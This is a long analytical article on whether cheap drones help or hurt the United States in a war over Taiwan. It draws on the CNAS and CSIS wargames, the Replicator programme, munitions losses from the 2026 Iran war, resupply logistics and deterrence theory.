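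Drones may be more useful for finding ships than for hitting them. Stacie Pettyjohn, who co-wrote the CNAS study, explained in USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024) that the United States has trouble hitting moving targets with long-range cruise missiles. CNAS cites a 2020 RAND study that proposed using hundreds of cheap, networked drones to guide anti-ship missiles to an invasion fleet. For this role, CNAS recommends many "good enough" long-range drones that the United States can accept losing, and a smaller number of stealthy ones for the most heavily defended areas. It also recommends simple autonomous attack drones to overwhelm the fleet's air defences.

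CNAS also suggested storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war. Flying them in after fighting began would be very risky and would tie up transport that other forces need. Storing them in advance avoids the cost of range, but China might treat it as a provocation, so CNAS advised weighing the military benefit against that danger.

Taiwan has since made some progress towards building such a stock itself. It plans to make drones at home, and around the time of the study Washington approved the sale to Taiwan of 720 Switchblade 300s and 291 Altius 600M-Vs, both loitering munitions, FlightGlobal reported. If Taiwan gets all of them, American forces will have less need to bring short-range drones and can concentrate on long-range weapons and on finding targets.

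### Replicator and its successors

Replicator was the Pentagon's first attempt to buy drones in bulk for a war with China. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, by August 2025. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, the programme engaged more than 500 companies and gave contracts to more than 30.

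The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline, according to current and former officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) also reported hundreds, though the exact number is classified. Responsible Statecraft, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, lists several causes of the shortfall. Some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and others existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones at once.

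In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026), a senator said that a programme called Drone Dominance buys the small FPV drones, while the new group leads on larger one-way attack drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the group had $225.9 million in 2026 and that the Pentagon wants about $54 billion for 2027.

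The group's whole 2026 budget would have bought about 6,500 LUCAS drones, roughly as many drones as Russia launches at Ukraine in a month. A tenth of the 2027 request would buy about 154,000. Congress decides how much of that request to fund, and drones bought in 2027 would still need launch sites within 800 km of their targets.

Uncrewed ships could provide some of those sites. Navy Captain Garrett Miller, cited in OODA Loop's *Could thousands of US ‘hellscape’ drone boats mess with PLA plans*, said the Navy expects to have more than 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, along with thousands of smaller drone boats and flying drones launched from other ships. Taiwanese analysts welcomed the plan but doubted it would help Taiwan much directly unless Taiwan also built its own drone fleet. They pointed to American difficulties with production, logistics and surveillance.

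Replicator's record is a reason to treat the 2030 date with caution, and the technology may also be late. While Replicator was still running, the Belfer Center judged that fully autonomous weapons, which can complete a mission with no human link, were at least five years from being good enough to help defend Taiwan. It expected Chinese jamming, guns and lasers to make semi-autonomous weapons less effective in the meantime. In a blockade, which it thought was China's most likely strategy, it expected American leaders to limit autonomous weapons mostly to gathering intelligence and laying smart mines.

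### What Iran did to American bases

American bases near Taiwan would face a much larger attack than any they have experienced. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, cites a 2024 Stimson Center study which found that China could close American and Japanese air bases for up to a month at the start of a war, using only part of its missile force. The study left out China's long-range drones, its aircraft and its naval missiles. One of those drones, the Sunflower, carries a 40 kg warhead and has a range of 2,000 km, enough to reach Okinawa but not Guam, unless China launches it from a ship.

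Hammes thinks a single Sunflower drone could put an aircraft carrier out of action, and points to three accidental fires that kept American carriers out of service for seven weeks to nine months. The accidents show how much harm a fire on board can do, but not how likely a drone is to start one, since it would first have to find the carrier and get past its escorts.

Iran carried out a smaller version of such an attack. The war began on 28 February 2026, and the first ceasefire came 39 days later. In the first four days Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. A week into the war, its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent, according to CSIS.

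A BBC Verify analysis found that Iran struck at least 20 American installations in eight countries, according to IBTimes UK's *How Did Iran Hit 20 US Bases and Destroy Dozens of Jets?* The New Arab reported 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment. The Pentagon's inspector general later acknowledged damage to hundreds of buildings, according to Fortune's *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026).

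Some of the targets mattered a great deal to operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, listed:

- radars and equipment for THAAD, the system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, in Jordan and at two sites in the United Arab Emirates
- five fuel storage sites on three bases
- an E-3 command aircraft and a refuelling tanker in Saudi Arabia

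The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists 81 aircraft, including drones, as lost or damaged. It cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that equipment losses had reached $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion by 1 August.

These counts do not separate drones from missiles, but the casualty figures are a little more informative. Iranian and allied forces killed seven American service members and wounded 417 up to the end of June, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). One drone killed six of the seven in March. After fighting resumed in the summer, an attack on an air base in Jordan killed four soldiers, The Jerusalem Post reported.

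Commanders moved staff out of Iran's range at the start of the war because normal staffing had become too dangerous, The New Arab reported, citing the Washington Post. They also spread the remaining forces across the region, often to new bases. According to Park's July CSIS update, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, these measures worked well enough that the attacks did not diminish American operations. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 39 days.

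Dispersing forces would be harder around Taiwan than it was in the Middle East, where the United States could use sites in many countries and fly B-52 bombers from Britain, well out of Iran's reach. The United States also spent months moving people and equipment into place, because it chose when the war would start. In the Pacific there are few places to disperse to between Okinawa, which China can hit with almost everything it has, and Guam, which is more than four times as far from Taiwan. China would also choose when a war over Taiwan began, so the United States could not count on having months to prepare.

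### The missiles spent on Iran

The interceptors that protect American bases in the Western Pacific are the same types that American forces fired at Iranian missiles. The table combines CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026) with figures taken directly from CSIS and from Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), which summarises an analysis by IISS, a London research institute. The Tomahawk total is inferred from the share used.

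| Missile | What it does | Stock before the war | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3) | shoots down missiles and aircraft | 2,330 | 759–827 left in July |
| THAAD | shoots down ballistic missiles | 452 | 234–278 left in July |
| Tomahawk | hits land targets from ships | about 3,000 | at least 1,000 fired by April |
| JASSM-ER | hits land targets from aircraft | no figure | about 1,100 fired by April |
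| Precision Strike Missile | hits targets from ground launchers | no figure | about 45 per cent used by April |

The stocks are secret, and estimates have changed. In spring, CSIS estimated that the pre-war THAAD stock was about 360 interceptors, which would mean that American forces had used between half and four-fifths of it by April. Based on the July figures, they had used less than half.

Cheap drones did not cause most of this loss. CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots or other very expensive interceptors at drones, although Gulf states may have done so early on. The Americans instead used guns on helicopters and planes, cheap interceptors when they had any, and air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million each. The Patriots and THAADs were used mainly against ballistic missiles, a job for which they have no good substitute. The fear that $35,000 drones would use up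 America's best interceptors therefore came true only in part.

Replacing the missiles will be slow. By July American forces had used or lost roughly 1,540 Patriots. Lockheed Martin builds about 600 a year and allies receive about half, so replacing the 1,540 would take about five years, or two and a half if the United States kept every missile. The company plans to build 2,000 a year by 2030, which would speed this up considerably, but CSIS says a missile takes two to four years to arrive once a contract is signed.

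Forecasts of when stocks will recover differ partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April 2026 | seven key missiles back to pre-war levels | one to four years |
| Admiral Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific | Tomahawks back to the pre-war level | 2031 |
| JINSA, July 2026 | four key missiles up to the levels the US defence strategy needs | about 3.5 to 6 years |

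Paparo's date comes from Seapower (2026). The last row comes from *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) by JINSA, an institute that campaigns for stronger American and Israeli defence. The war worsened an existing shortage of interceptors. Before it began, the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that the shortage would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026). In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan to match production and funding to what the forces need, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

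The war also drew forces away from the Pacific. According to CSIS, naval forces left the region for the Middle East and would return after the war. Early reports said that the United States had also moved a whole THAAD battery from South Korea, but according to Small Wars Journal (2026), it more likely sent only parts, to repair batteries in the Middle East. Japan, which is buying 400 Tomahawks to defend itself against China, has reportedly heard that they may arrive late.

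The US stock of long-range anti-ship missiles, which would matter most against an invasion fleet, is almost intact because they played little or no part in the war with Iran, according to CSIS. But there were few to begin with, and they would run down quickly against a navy the size of China's. In November, while President Trump considered going back to war with Iran, some munition stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short, according to Park (2026) in *Munition Inventories*.

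### Reloading and resupply

American warships cannot yet reload their missile tubes at sea, so an empty ship has to go back to port. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks. Suppose it fires everything in a day off Taiwan, sails to port at 20 knots, spends a day loading and comes back. The table shows how many ships the Navy would need in rotation to have one firing every day.

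| Port | Sailing there and back | Ships needed |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa | 1.4 days | 3 or 4 |
| Guam | 6 days | 8 |
| Hawaii | 18 days | 20 |
| San Diego | 25 days | 27 |

If a ship's missiles lasted five days instead of one, the Navy would need two or three ships to keep one in the fight if they reloaded at Guam, and about six if they reloaded at San Diego. Whether the missiles lasted one day or five, losing the nearer ports would reduce American firepower more than losing several ships. A drone or missile that wrecks a crane or an ammunition store on Okinawa therefore makes American strength decline faster with distance, even if no warship is hit.

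Aircraft have a similar problem. A fighter that can fly several hundred kilometres and back cannot reach Taiwan from Guam without refuelling in the air several times. The tankers are large, slow and hard to hide on the ground, and Iran hit at least one.

Cargo planes cannot make up for lost ships either. Up to the end of June, the US military flew more than 1,500 air transport missions for the war with Iran, peaking at 30 to 40 a day into the region, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. If each had carried 36 tonnes, a typical load for the large C-17, they would have delivered about 54,000 tonnes. Five or six ships carrying 10,000 tonnes each could deliver that in one trip. The airlifted total would be about a tonne for each of the 50,000 service members in the region over four months of war, including ammunition.

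Most supplies for a war over Taiwan would therefore have to come by sea, in merchant ships with few defences. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have shown the risk to such ships. Between October 2023 and March 2025 they targeted American warships more than 170 times and commercial ships 145 times, according to Department of Defense figures that Hammes cites. They never hit a US Navy ship, but they sank two merchant ships and killed four sailors. Defending against them cost the United States more than $1 billion, or about $3 million per attack.

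CSIS found that the U.S. Navy used fewer expensive interceptors as it learned to shoot down Houthi drones and missiles by cheaper means. But China could attack on a far larger scale and from many more directions, and the Navy's escort ships would use up missiles that they could replace only in port.

### Who gains more from cheap weapons?

Hammes makes the most developed case that drones help a distant power. He wants the United States to stop relying on a few expensive ships and aircraft and mass-produce missiles and drones that fit inside ordinary shipping containers. An enemy cannot tell these weapons from normal cargo until they fire, so it cannot easily destroy them first. Hammes argues that defence has become stronger than attack because attackers have to move, as China's army would around Taiwan, and movement gives them away.

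Storing attack drones on Okinawa is attractive because they are cheap. Ten thousand LUCAS drones in containers there would cost $350 million, as much as about 135 JASSMs. If China destroyed half of them on the ground and stopped 90 per cent of the rest, 500 would still arrive, at a cost of $700,000 per arriving drone, half the price of one Harpoon. This assumes that Japan agrees to host the drones and that they can find moving ships, which is still the least proven part of autonomy. Each drone's small warhead would also do less damage to a ship than a Harpoon would.

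Crewless ships don't need a host country's permission and put no sailors at risk. The Belfer Center thinks commanders will be more willing to send uncrewed weapons close to China because they are smaller and need fewer people. A medium-sized crewless ship would also be able to carry short-range drones across the Pacific, which is too wide for them to cross on their own. But the ship still needs fuel, repairs and a port to reload in, so the table above still applies to it.

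In the Iran war, American drones helped destroy Iranian radars and anti-aircraft guns, which opened the way for aircraft with cheap bombs, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2026). CSIS found that once those defences were gone, American forces could switch from $2.6 million missiles to guided bombs that cost under $100,000 and do the same damage. LUCAS drones contributed little because there were too few to match the salvos that Iran and Russia fire. China has far stronger air defences than Iran, so American aircraft would have to wait longer to use cheap bombs, if they could use them at all.

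The opposite case rests on China being closer to Taiwan. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) warns that China could launch drone swarms from land, ships and aircraft against American ships coming to Taiwan's aid. Pettyjohn and Campbell's *Countering the Swarm* (2026) says drones will probably be an unavoidable threat to American forces in any future war, because cheap drones have ended the near-monopoly on precision strikes that the United States held for decades. Hammes's containers would also work for China, which owns more than 9,000 large merchant ships. He warns that one of these ships could launch missiles from off the US coast at American bombers on their home airfields.

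Cheap drones favour the side closer to the fighting, which near Taiwan is nearly always China. American drones help offset this if they are already within a few hundred kilometres when the war starts. Drones stored in California would have to be shipped across the Pacific along with fuel and shells. The value of the Pentagon's $54 billion therefore depends heavily on agreements with Japan, and perhaps with Taiwan, about what it can store there and how well it can hide those stocks.

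## What do the wargames find?

Wargames are one way to study how China's shipping, Taiwan's defences and American aircraft would interact in a war over Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a CSIS study, found that an invasion usually fails if Taiwan fights, the United States joins within days and American aircraft can use bases in Japan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), also from CSIS, found that Taiwan needs American help to survive a blockade by China's armed forces. Neither game was designed to show what large numbers of cheap drones would change.

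### People, rules and dice

In a wargame, people make the decisions for each side, and rules or an umpire settle what happens when their forces meet. A computer model has no players and works out the result from numbers and fixed instructions. Cancian and colleagues give an example of how fixed instructions can go wrong. If a model's instructions are for aircraft to attack ships from as far away as possible, it may keep sending them in closer once the long-range missiles run out, until no aircraft are left, whereas a human player would pick another target.

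Officers play some wargames as training. Researchers use others as experiments, for instance to test whether leaders react differently to losing a drone than to losing a pilot. CSIS designed its wargame to analyse a military problem, so it based the rules on past wars and weapons tests and left as little as possible to an umpire's judgement.

Its rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles works like this. About 15 per cent of the missiles fail at or soon after launch. The ship fires two interceptors at each of the rest, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so together they stop 91 per cent. Of the missiles that remain, a tenth miss, and last-ditch defences and jamming stop 70 per cent of the others:

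`0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.02`

Only about 2 per cent of the missiles hit. CSIS also allowed for rare blunders by the defenders, which raised the average to 7.4 per cent, or 5.6 per cent for slower missiles. Players then rolled a 20-sided die to find out how many missiles in each salvo of 25 got through.

These odds are far lower than those in the CNAS salvo estimate, a calculation rather than a wargame, in which half the working missiles get through and hit. At 5.6 per cent, the estimate's 50 Harpoons would damage about one ship instead of eight.

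### What repeated runs can show

CSIS ran the invasion game 24 times. Three runs used the "base" scenario, which set every assumption to its most likely value, and the other 21 changed one or more assumptions. There were 25 uncertain assumptions. With only two possible values for each, there are 2^25, or about 33.6 million, combinations.

Repeating a wargame guards against freak results. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. That game alone would have made an invasion look hopeless.

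But there are too few runs to estimate each side's odds of winning. If China would win a third of all games played on the base assumptions, three runs would still contain no Chinese victory 30 per cent of the time. Cancian and colleagues do not claim to give odds, and they treat the losses in each run as illustrations. The runs are more useful for showing which assumptions change the course of the war.

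### The invasion game

The game is set in 2026. Each turn covers three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks. The base scenario assumes that Taiwan resists, that the United States fights from the start, and that Japan lets American forces use their bases there but fights only if China attacks Japanese territory. China has 96 large landing ships and ferries and can put about 8,000 troops ashore on the first day.

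China begins every run with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force. China then always gets troops ashore, but it has to capture a port or airfield and keep it working before it runs out of ships. The table gives average losses for each group of runs.

| Scenario | Runs | Result | Aircraft lost (US / Japan / China) | Ships lost (US / Japan / China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | two Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China | 270 / 112 / 155 | 17 / 26 / 138 |
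| Pessimistic for Taiwan | 18 or 19 | mostly stalemates, some Chinese defeats, no Chinese victory | 484 / 161 / 327 | 14 / 14 / 113 |
| Optimistic for Taiwan | 2 | two Chinese defeats | 200 / 90 / 18 | 8 / 16 / 129 |
| Taiwan alone | 1 | China takes the island in 70 days | 0 / 0 / 240 | 0 / 0 / 34 |
| "Ragnarok" | 1 | Chinese victory | no totals | 62 / 0 / two-thirds of the landing fleet |

Ragnarok was designed to find out what China would need to win against American intervention. It kept Japan neutral and left out the American bombers.

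The report's figures don't always agree. Subtracting the other groups from the 24 runs leaves 17 pessimistic ones, but the text mentions both 18 and 19 and gives results that add up to only 15. Average American aircraft losses in the base scenario are 270 in one place and 283 in another. These discrepancies don't change the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

In the base scenario, China lost 138 ships, including 86 landing ships and ferries, about 90 per cent of those it had. By the end, some 30,000 Chinese troops held about 7 per cent of Taiwan and were supplied only by air drops.

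American forces suffered about 7,000 casualties in three weeks, including 3,200 dead, which is more than half the number of Americans killed in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. On the designers' assumptions, China had about 10,000 dead, three-quarters of them at sea, and most of its troops ashore would be captured. Taiwan's army had 3,500 casualties in the base scenario, 22,000 in the pessimistic runs and 85,000 when Taiwan fought alone.

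The game's most outdated assumption is about China's shipping. It gives China 30 civilian ferries. Shugart estimates that military and civilian ships together could land 60,000 troops in a first wave, and China has since tested its pier barges and landed vehicles from civilian craft on open beaches. A faster build-up would give the Americans less time to sink the fleet, so a new version of the game might well go worse for Taiwan.

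### How distance worked in the game

Fighters based on Okinawa could spend longer over Taiwan than fighters based anywhere else, but they were within range of nearly everything China had. About 90 per cent of the aircraft the United States and its allies lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

American players therefore had to choose between keeping aircraft far away and risking them at forward bases, and either extreme went badly. In two pessimistic runs, they rushed aircraft forward, lost 774 and 750 of them, and got only a stalemate. A very cautious player lost 392 and did no better. Players who mixed the two approaches did somewhat better.

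Bombers avoided much of this problem. They could fly from Hawaii, Alaska or Australia, out of reach of most Chinese missiles, and launch their own from outside the range of China's air defences. A squadron of 12 carried about 200 missiles, so their strike gradient was fairly flat as long as the missiles lasted. The United States used up its entire stock of about 450 LRASMs, which are stealthy anti-ship missiles, within the first week in every run of the base scenario.

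Four submarines in the strait sank about eight landing ships and eight escorts or decoys every half-week, but a fifth of the submarines were lost over the same period. The survivors had to spend time travelling back to Japan, Guam or Wake Island to reload.

Supplying Taiwan was the hardest part of projecting power. No cargo ship got through, and in one run an American brigade being flown in lost two of its three battalions, about 2,000 soldiers, before they landed. A Marine missile unit already on the island sank about five large landing ships, then ran out of missiles and fought on as infantry. For American forces, arriving before the war began mattered more than a few hundred kilometres of distance.

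### The blockade game

CSIS ran the blockade game 26 times. In 21 runs, it fixed how far each side would go. China's limit was either boarding merchant ships, using submarines and mines, openly attacking ships and their escorts, or fighting a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four levels, from Taiwan defending only its own waters to American strikes on the mainland. In the other five runs, players could escalate as they liked, and two of those runs ended in general war.

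According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), each run of the war game simulated 20 weeks. The designers varied Japan's involvement, the number of cargo ships available, the protection of Taiwan's infrastructure and the deadliness of China's missiles.

In the wargames, Taiwan could defeat a blockade by Chinese coastguard and militia boats without help. Once China used submarines and mines, it sank 40 per cent of the ships heading for Taiwan, even when Taiwan made its greatest effort and the United States sent it munitions. Taiwan needs roughly ten average shiploads a day, so about 17 ships would have to set out daily, with crews who knew the risk. About seven of those ships would sink each day, or about 200 a month.

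When the United States intervened, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, though often with huge losses. Even the lower levels of fighting caused thousands of casualties, and at the higher levels the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. China's losses were often greater.

Distance affected the games mainly through merchant shipping. Cancian expects ordinary shipping companies to stay away, so foreign cargo would have to be moved in Japan, Guam or Australia onto ships under Taiwanese or allied control. Without the Japanese ports, delivering the same cargo would take several times as many ships, because Guam is so much farther from Taiwan.

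### How long the lights would stay on

Taiwan imported over 94 per cent of its energy in 2024, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Gas produced 43 per cent of its electricity and coal 39 per cent. Gas is hard to store. The Strategist's *Taiwan worsens its vulnerability to a Chinese energy blockade* reports that gas stocks cover 12 days of normal use and coal stocks cover 42.

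In the blockade game, gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks if no more arrived. Combining these figures with the 2024 electricity mix gives a rough timetable for the loss of electricity, assuming that Taiwan doesn't ration power and that the remaining plants run no harder than usual.

| Time without imports | Fuel that has run out | Share of normal electricity left |
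|---|---|---|
| First 10 days | none | 100% |
| Day 10 to week 7 | gas | about 57% |
| Weeks 7 to 20 | gas and coal | about 17% |
| After week 20 | gas, coal and oil | about 16% |

According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times, CSIS's own figure for electricity is roughly 20 per cent after coal runs out in week nine. That would barely cover emergency services. Nuclear power accounts for about a quarter of the 17 per cent in the table, and Cancian advised Taiwan to keep its last nuclear plant open. Food was not a problem in the game.

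People in Taiwan disagree about how long the island could hold out. In Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On*, an adviser to a KMT lawmaker says it could not survive a month, while another expert puts the reserves at 40 days or more. Both could be right about the fuel, since after a month Taiwan would still have coal but only a little over half its usual electricity. The argument is about how much hardship people would accept.

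Bigger gas reserves would help only slightly. Taiwan has required importers to hold at least seven days' supply since 2021, and the minimum rises to 14 days in 2027, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. Taiwan already holds about 12 days' supply, so the new rule would add about two days.

The weapons in the Hellscape plan would do little to help a gas tanker reach Taiwan. Cancian notes that breaking a blockade takes surface ships, aircraft and some ability to attack.

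### Which change matters most?

The invasion runs allow a rough ranking of bases, missiles and Taiwan's own resistance. They give no direct answer about drones.

| Change | How CSIS tested it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan surrenders early | not played | China wins |
| The United States stays out | one run | China takes the whole island |
| Japan closes its bases to American forces | one run, also without American bombers | China wins |
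| Taiwan's army is slow to react | some of the pessimistic runs | China gains much more ground |
| The main American cruise missile can't hit ships | all the pessimistic runs | China's fleet survives longer |
| Ships' missile defences work badly | both optimistic runs | China's fleet sinks faster |
| Either side has many more drones | not tested | unknown |

Other factors matter only if Taiwan resists. The designers assumed it would, reasoning that a game about a war can't include a surrender before the war starts, and tested only how well its army fought. A four-day delay in the army's reaction helped China a good deal, especially when China landed in the lightly defended south, as it did in 21 of the 24 runs.

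Bases in Japan matter more than missiles, though the evidence is weaker than the designers' word "decisive" suggests. The losing run without those bases also removed the bombers, so it can't show whether bombers alone could have saved Taiwan. The designers thought they might if they had enough long-range anti-ship missiles.

CSIS's base scenario gives the United States 3,650 JASSM-ERs and assumes that this cruise missile, designed for land targets, can also hit ships to some extent. When CSIS changed only that assumption, three runs produced one Chinese defeat and two stalemates that were going against China. More long-range anti-ship missiles therefore made the defence faster and reduced its losses, but China didn't take the island in the runs with fewer. By April 2026 the United States had fired about 1,100 JASSM-ERs at Iran, almost a third of the number in the game.

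### Where drones would fit

The invasion game has counters for aircraft squadrons, ground units, groups of ships and submarines, but none for one-way attack drones, FPV drones or sea drones. Its designers included only weapons that a country had already demonstrated or had firm plans to field, and they finished when the war in Ukraine was less than a year old. They did recommend that crewless ships sail with American carriers as decoys. They also recommended that undersea drones take over simple jobs from submarines, such as laying mines, because losing a submarine costs about $3 billion and may kill 135 people.

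CNAS's 2024 tabletop exercise on drones found that China was better placed to use them, but that finding doesn't show how many drones it would take to change who wins.

The run in which Taiwan fought alone gives a rough idea of how many drones it would take to replace American forces. Taiwan's coastal missiles sank 17 landing ships and 17 escorts in the first ten days, before China destroyed the launchers or they ran out of missiles. In the base scenario, with American help, China lost 86 landing ships. Drones would have to sink or disable about 70 more landing ships to make up the difference. Using the guesses in the CNAS estimate, that would take 2,800 one-way drones, or 14,000 if Chinese ships stopped nine in ten. Both figures assume that every hit is on a landing ship.

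Drones could also help by wearing down the defences of Chinese ships. When CSIS assumed that 25 per cent of anti-ship missiles hit, close to the historical rate of 27 per cent against ships that were alert and fought back, China's fleet sank much faster. Drones that made Chinese crews waste interceptors would raise the hit rate too, though CSIS did not test by how much.

China would gain from drones too, and possibly more. It often used up its best missiles in the game, after which American aircraft and ships could operate closer to Taiwan. One-way drones that can reach Okinawa could keep hitting parked aircraft after the missiles were gone. Concrete shelters would protect aircraft well against small warheads, and CSIS priced 400 of them at $2.4 billion.

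### Criticisms and replies

Some American wargamers doubt that games can analyse a war and think they are better for telling stories and raising questions. Players also bring their own habits to a game. Cancian and colleagues concede that Japan's moves in theirs reflected what Americans would like Japan to do, and a Chinese commander may not think like an American analyst playing one. To limit this, they brought in outside players, who tried ideas the designers had not thought of, and used fixed rules to decide every battle, so that players' opinions could affect the plan but not the result of an attack.

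The wargames also use only public data, which is a weakness. The designers reply that secret figures can be wrong and that fewer people can check them. Before the US Air Force fielded the AIM-9J air-to-air missile in Vietnam, classified tests projected a 92 per cent hit rate, but the missile's hit rate in combat was 13 per cent. The designers concede that secret information about cyber and space weapons might change their results.

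Classified American games reportedly go much worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues suggest many of them cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest, or are designed to find flaws in a plan. They also think models built from weapons data make a landing look too easy. These explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because the games are classified.

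Two careful teams can get very different results from the same aircraft if they choose different combat odds, and this choice may matter more than secrecy. In a wargame that American war colleges use, one attack by a modern fighter has a 50 per cent chance of destroying another. CSIS chose much lower odds because air forces have usually lost aircraft on less than 1 per cent of flights, and on about 2 per cent even in the Battle of Britain.

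The rules treat jamming crudely for a war that would depend on it. The missile rule includes it in a single 70 per cent figure for all last-ditch defences, and a cyberattack can cut the capacity of some Chinese ports by a fifth for one turn. That may be good enough for missiles that find their own targets, but it would not be for drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation, because jamming can stop them from arriving at all.

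The rules also stay the same throughout each game, so neither side learns. This matters little in a three-week game, but the run in which Taiwan fights alone lasts ten weeks and the blockade lasts 20. Ukraine's defences against Russian jet drones improved a great deal in about three months of 2026. In the ten-week run, Taiwan's guns fire half as often after two months because shells run short, but neither side's soldiers ever find a better way to use what they have left.

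## Do cheap drones make war over Taiwan more or less likely?

Wargames begin after one side has decided to fight, but cheap drones could also change that decision. They probably make an invasion less attractive to China and harassment more attractive. Their effect on a blockade is harder to judge and may matter most, because a blockade could grow into a war that neither side planned.

### The defender and the nearer side

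Offence-defence theory links the risk of war to the cost of attacking. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann measure that cost by dividing what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory by what the defender spends to keep it. When this ratio is high, states can protect themselves without threatening others and have less reason to attempt conquest. Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera expected states to use force more readily when leaders think technology has made attacking cheaper. *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, a paper from the Stockholm institute ISDP, applies Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to Taiwan. It concludes that drones can help the defender by raising the attacker's losses, complicating its supply and making it less sure of the outcome. That advantage lasts only while Taiwan can pay for enough drones, keep producing them and adapt to China's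 countermeasures.

If drones favour the defender, they make territory harder to take than to keep. If they favour the nearer side, they may help the attacker. On Taiwan's beaches the defender is also the nearer side, so drones would help Taiwan in either case. The difference matters in the waters east of Taiwan, where the United States would be defending a partner but China would be closer. Drones that favour the nearer side would protect Taiwan's beaches but weaken the prospect of American help, which is part of what deters China.

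### Denial, and what Beijing believes

The main argument that drones keep the peace is denial, which means deterring an attack by making it likely to fail. Let V be what control of Taiwan is worth to China's leaders, p the chance that an invasion succeeds, and C the cost of the war:

`value of invading = p × V − C`

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of success (V) is 100, the losses from trying (C) are 40 and the chance of success is 50 per cent. Invading is then worth 10. If drones cut the chance to 35 per cent, it is worth −5, even if they sink no more ships than before. So if the decision is close, drones can deter an invasion by modestly lowering its chance of success, without making a landing impossible.

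However, deterrence depends on what Beijing believes its odds are. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), by Ian Easton, a professor at the China Maritime Studies Institute, provides the best evidence of those beliefs. It examines Chinese reactions to Replicator and to the American idea of a Hellscape, a term US commanders first used in August 2023. In public, officials were scornful. A defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocate Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell". The armed forces' main media outlet called the United States a paper tiger and said Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived.

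Many Chinese military experts took the idea more seriously and saw the use of large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war. Some also suspected a ploy to weaken China's resolve and force it to spend money on countermeasures. Easton concludes that the plans worry the Communist Party authorities, but that they probably doubt the Americans have made them work.

That doubt is reasonable so far, since Replicator fell far short of its target. Chinese officials also have reasons to sound unafraid in public, so their statements are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks. *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow, 2025) found that PLA analysts have assumed for decades that US forces would intervene over Taiwan, possibly with strikes on the mainland. Drones that Taiwan could use without American help might therefore add more to deterrence than another American promise. But a convincing demonstration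 of those drones would also show China what to jam.

### Cheap losses and more incidents

States may take more risks with machines than with people. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that armed drones can lower the political threshold for using force because they seem low-risk to the state that owns them. Opponents also shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the drones that Russia flew into their airspace in 2025, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonia's airspace that year, NATO pilots intercepted them without firing.

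One counterargument is that each of these incidents is less dangerous. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team faced a crisis in which a fictional country, Katunia, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

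| What the teams proposed or discussed | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military mission to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Only diplomacy, shows of force or similar steps | 4 | 0 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

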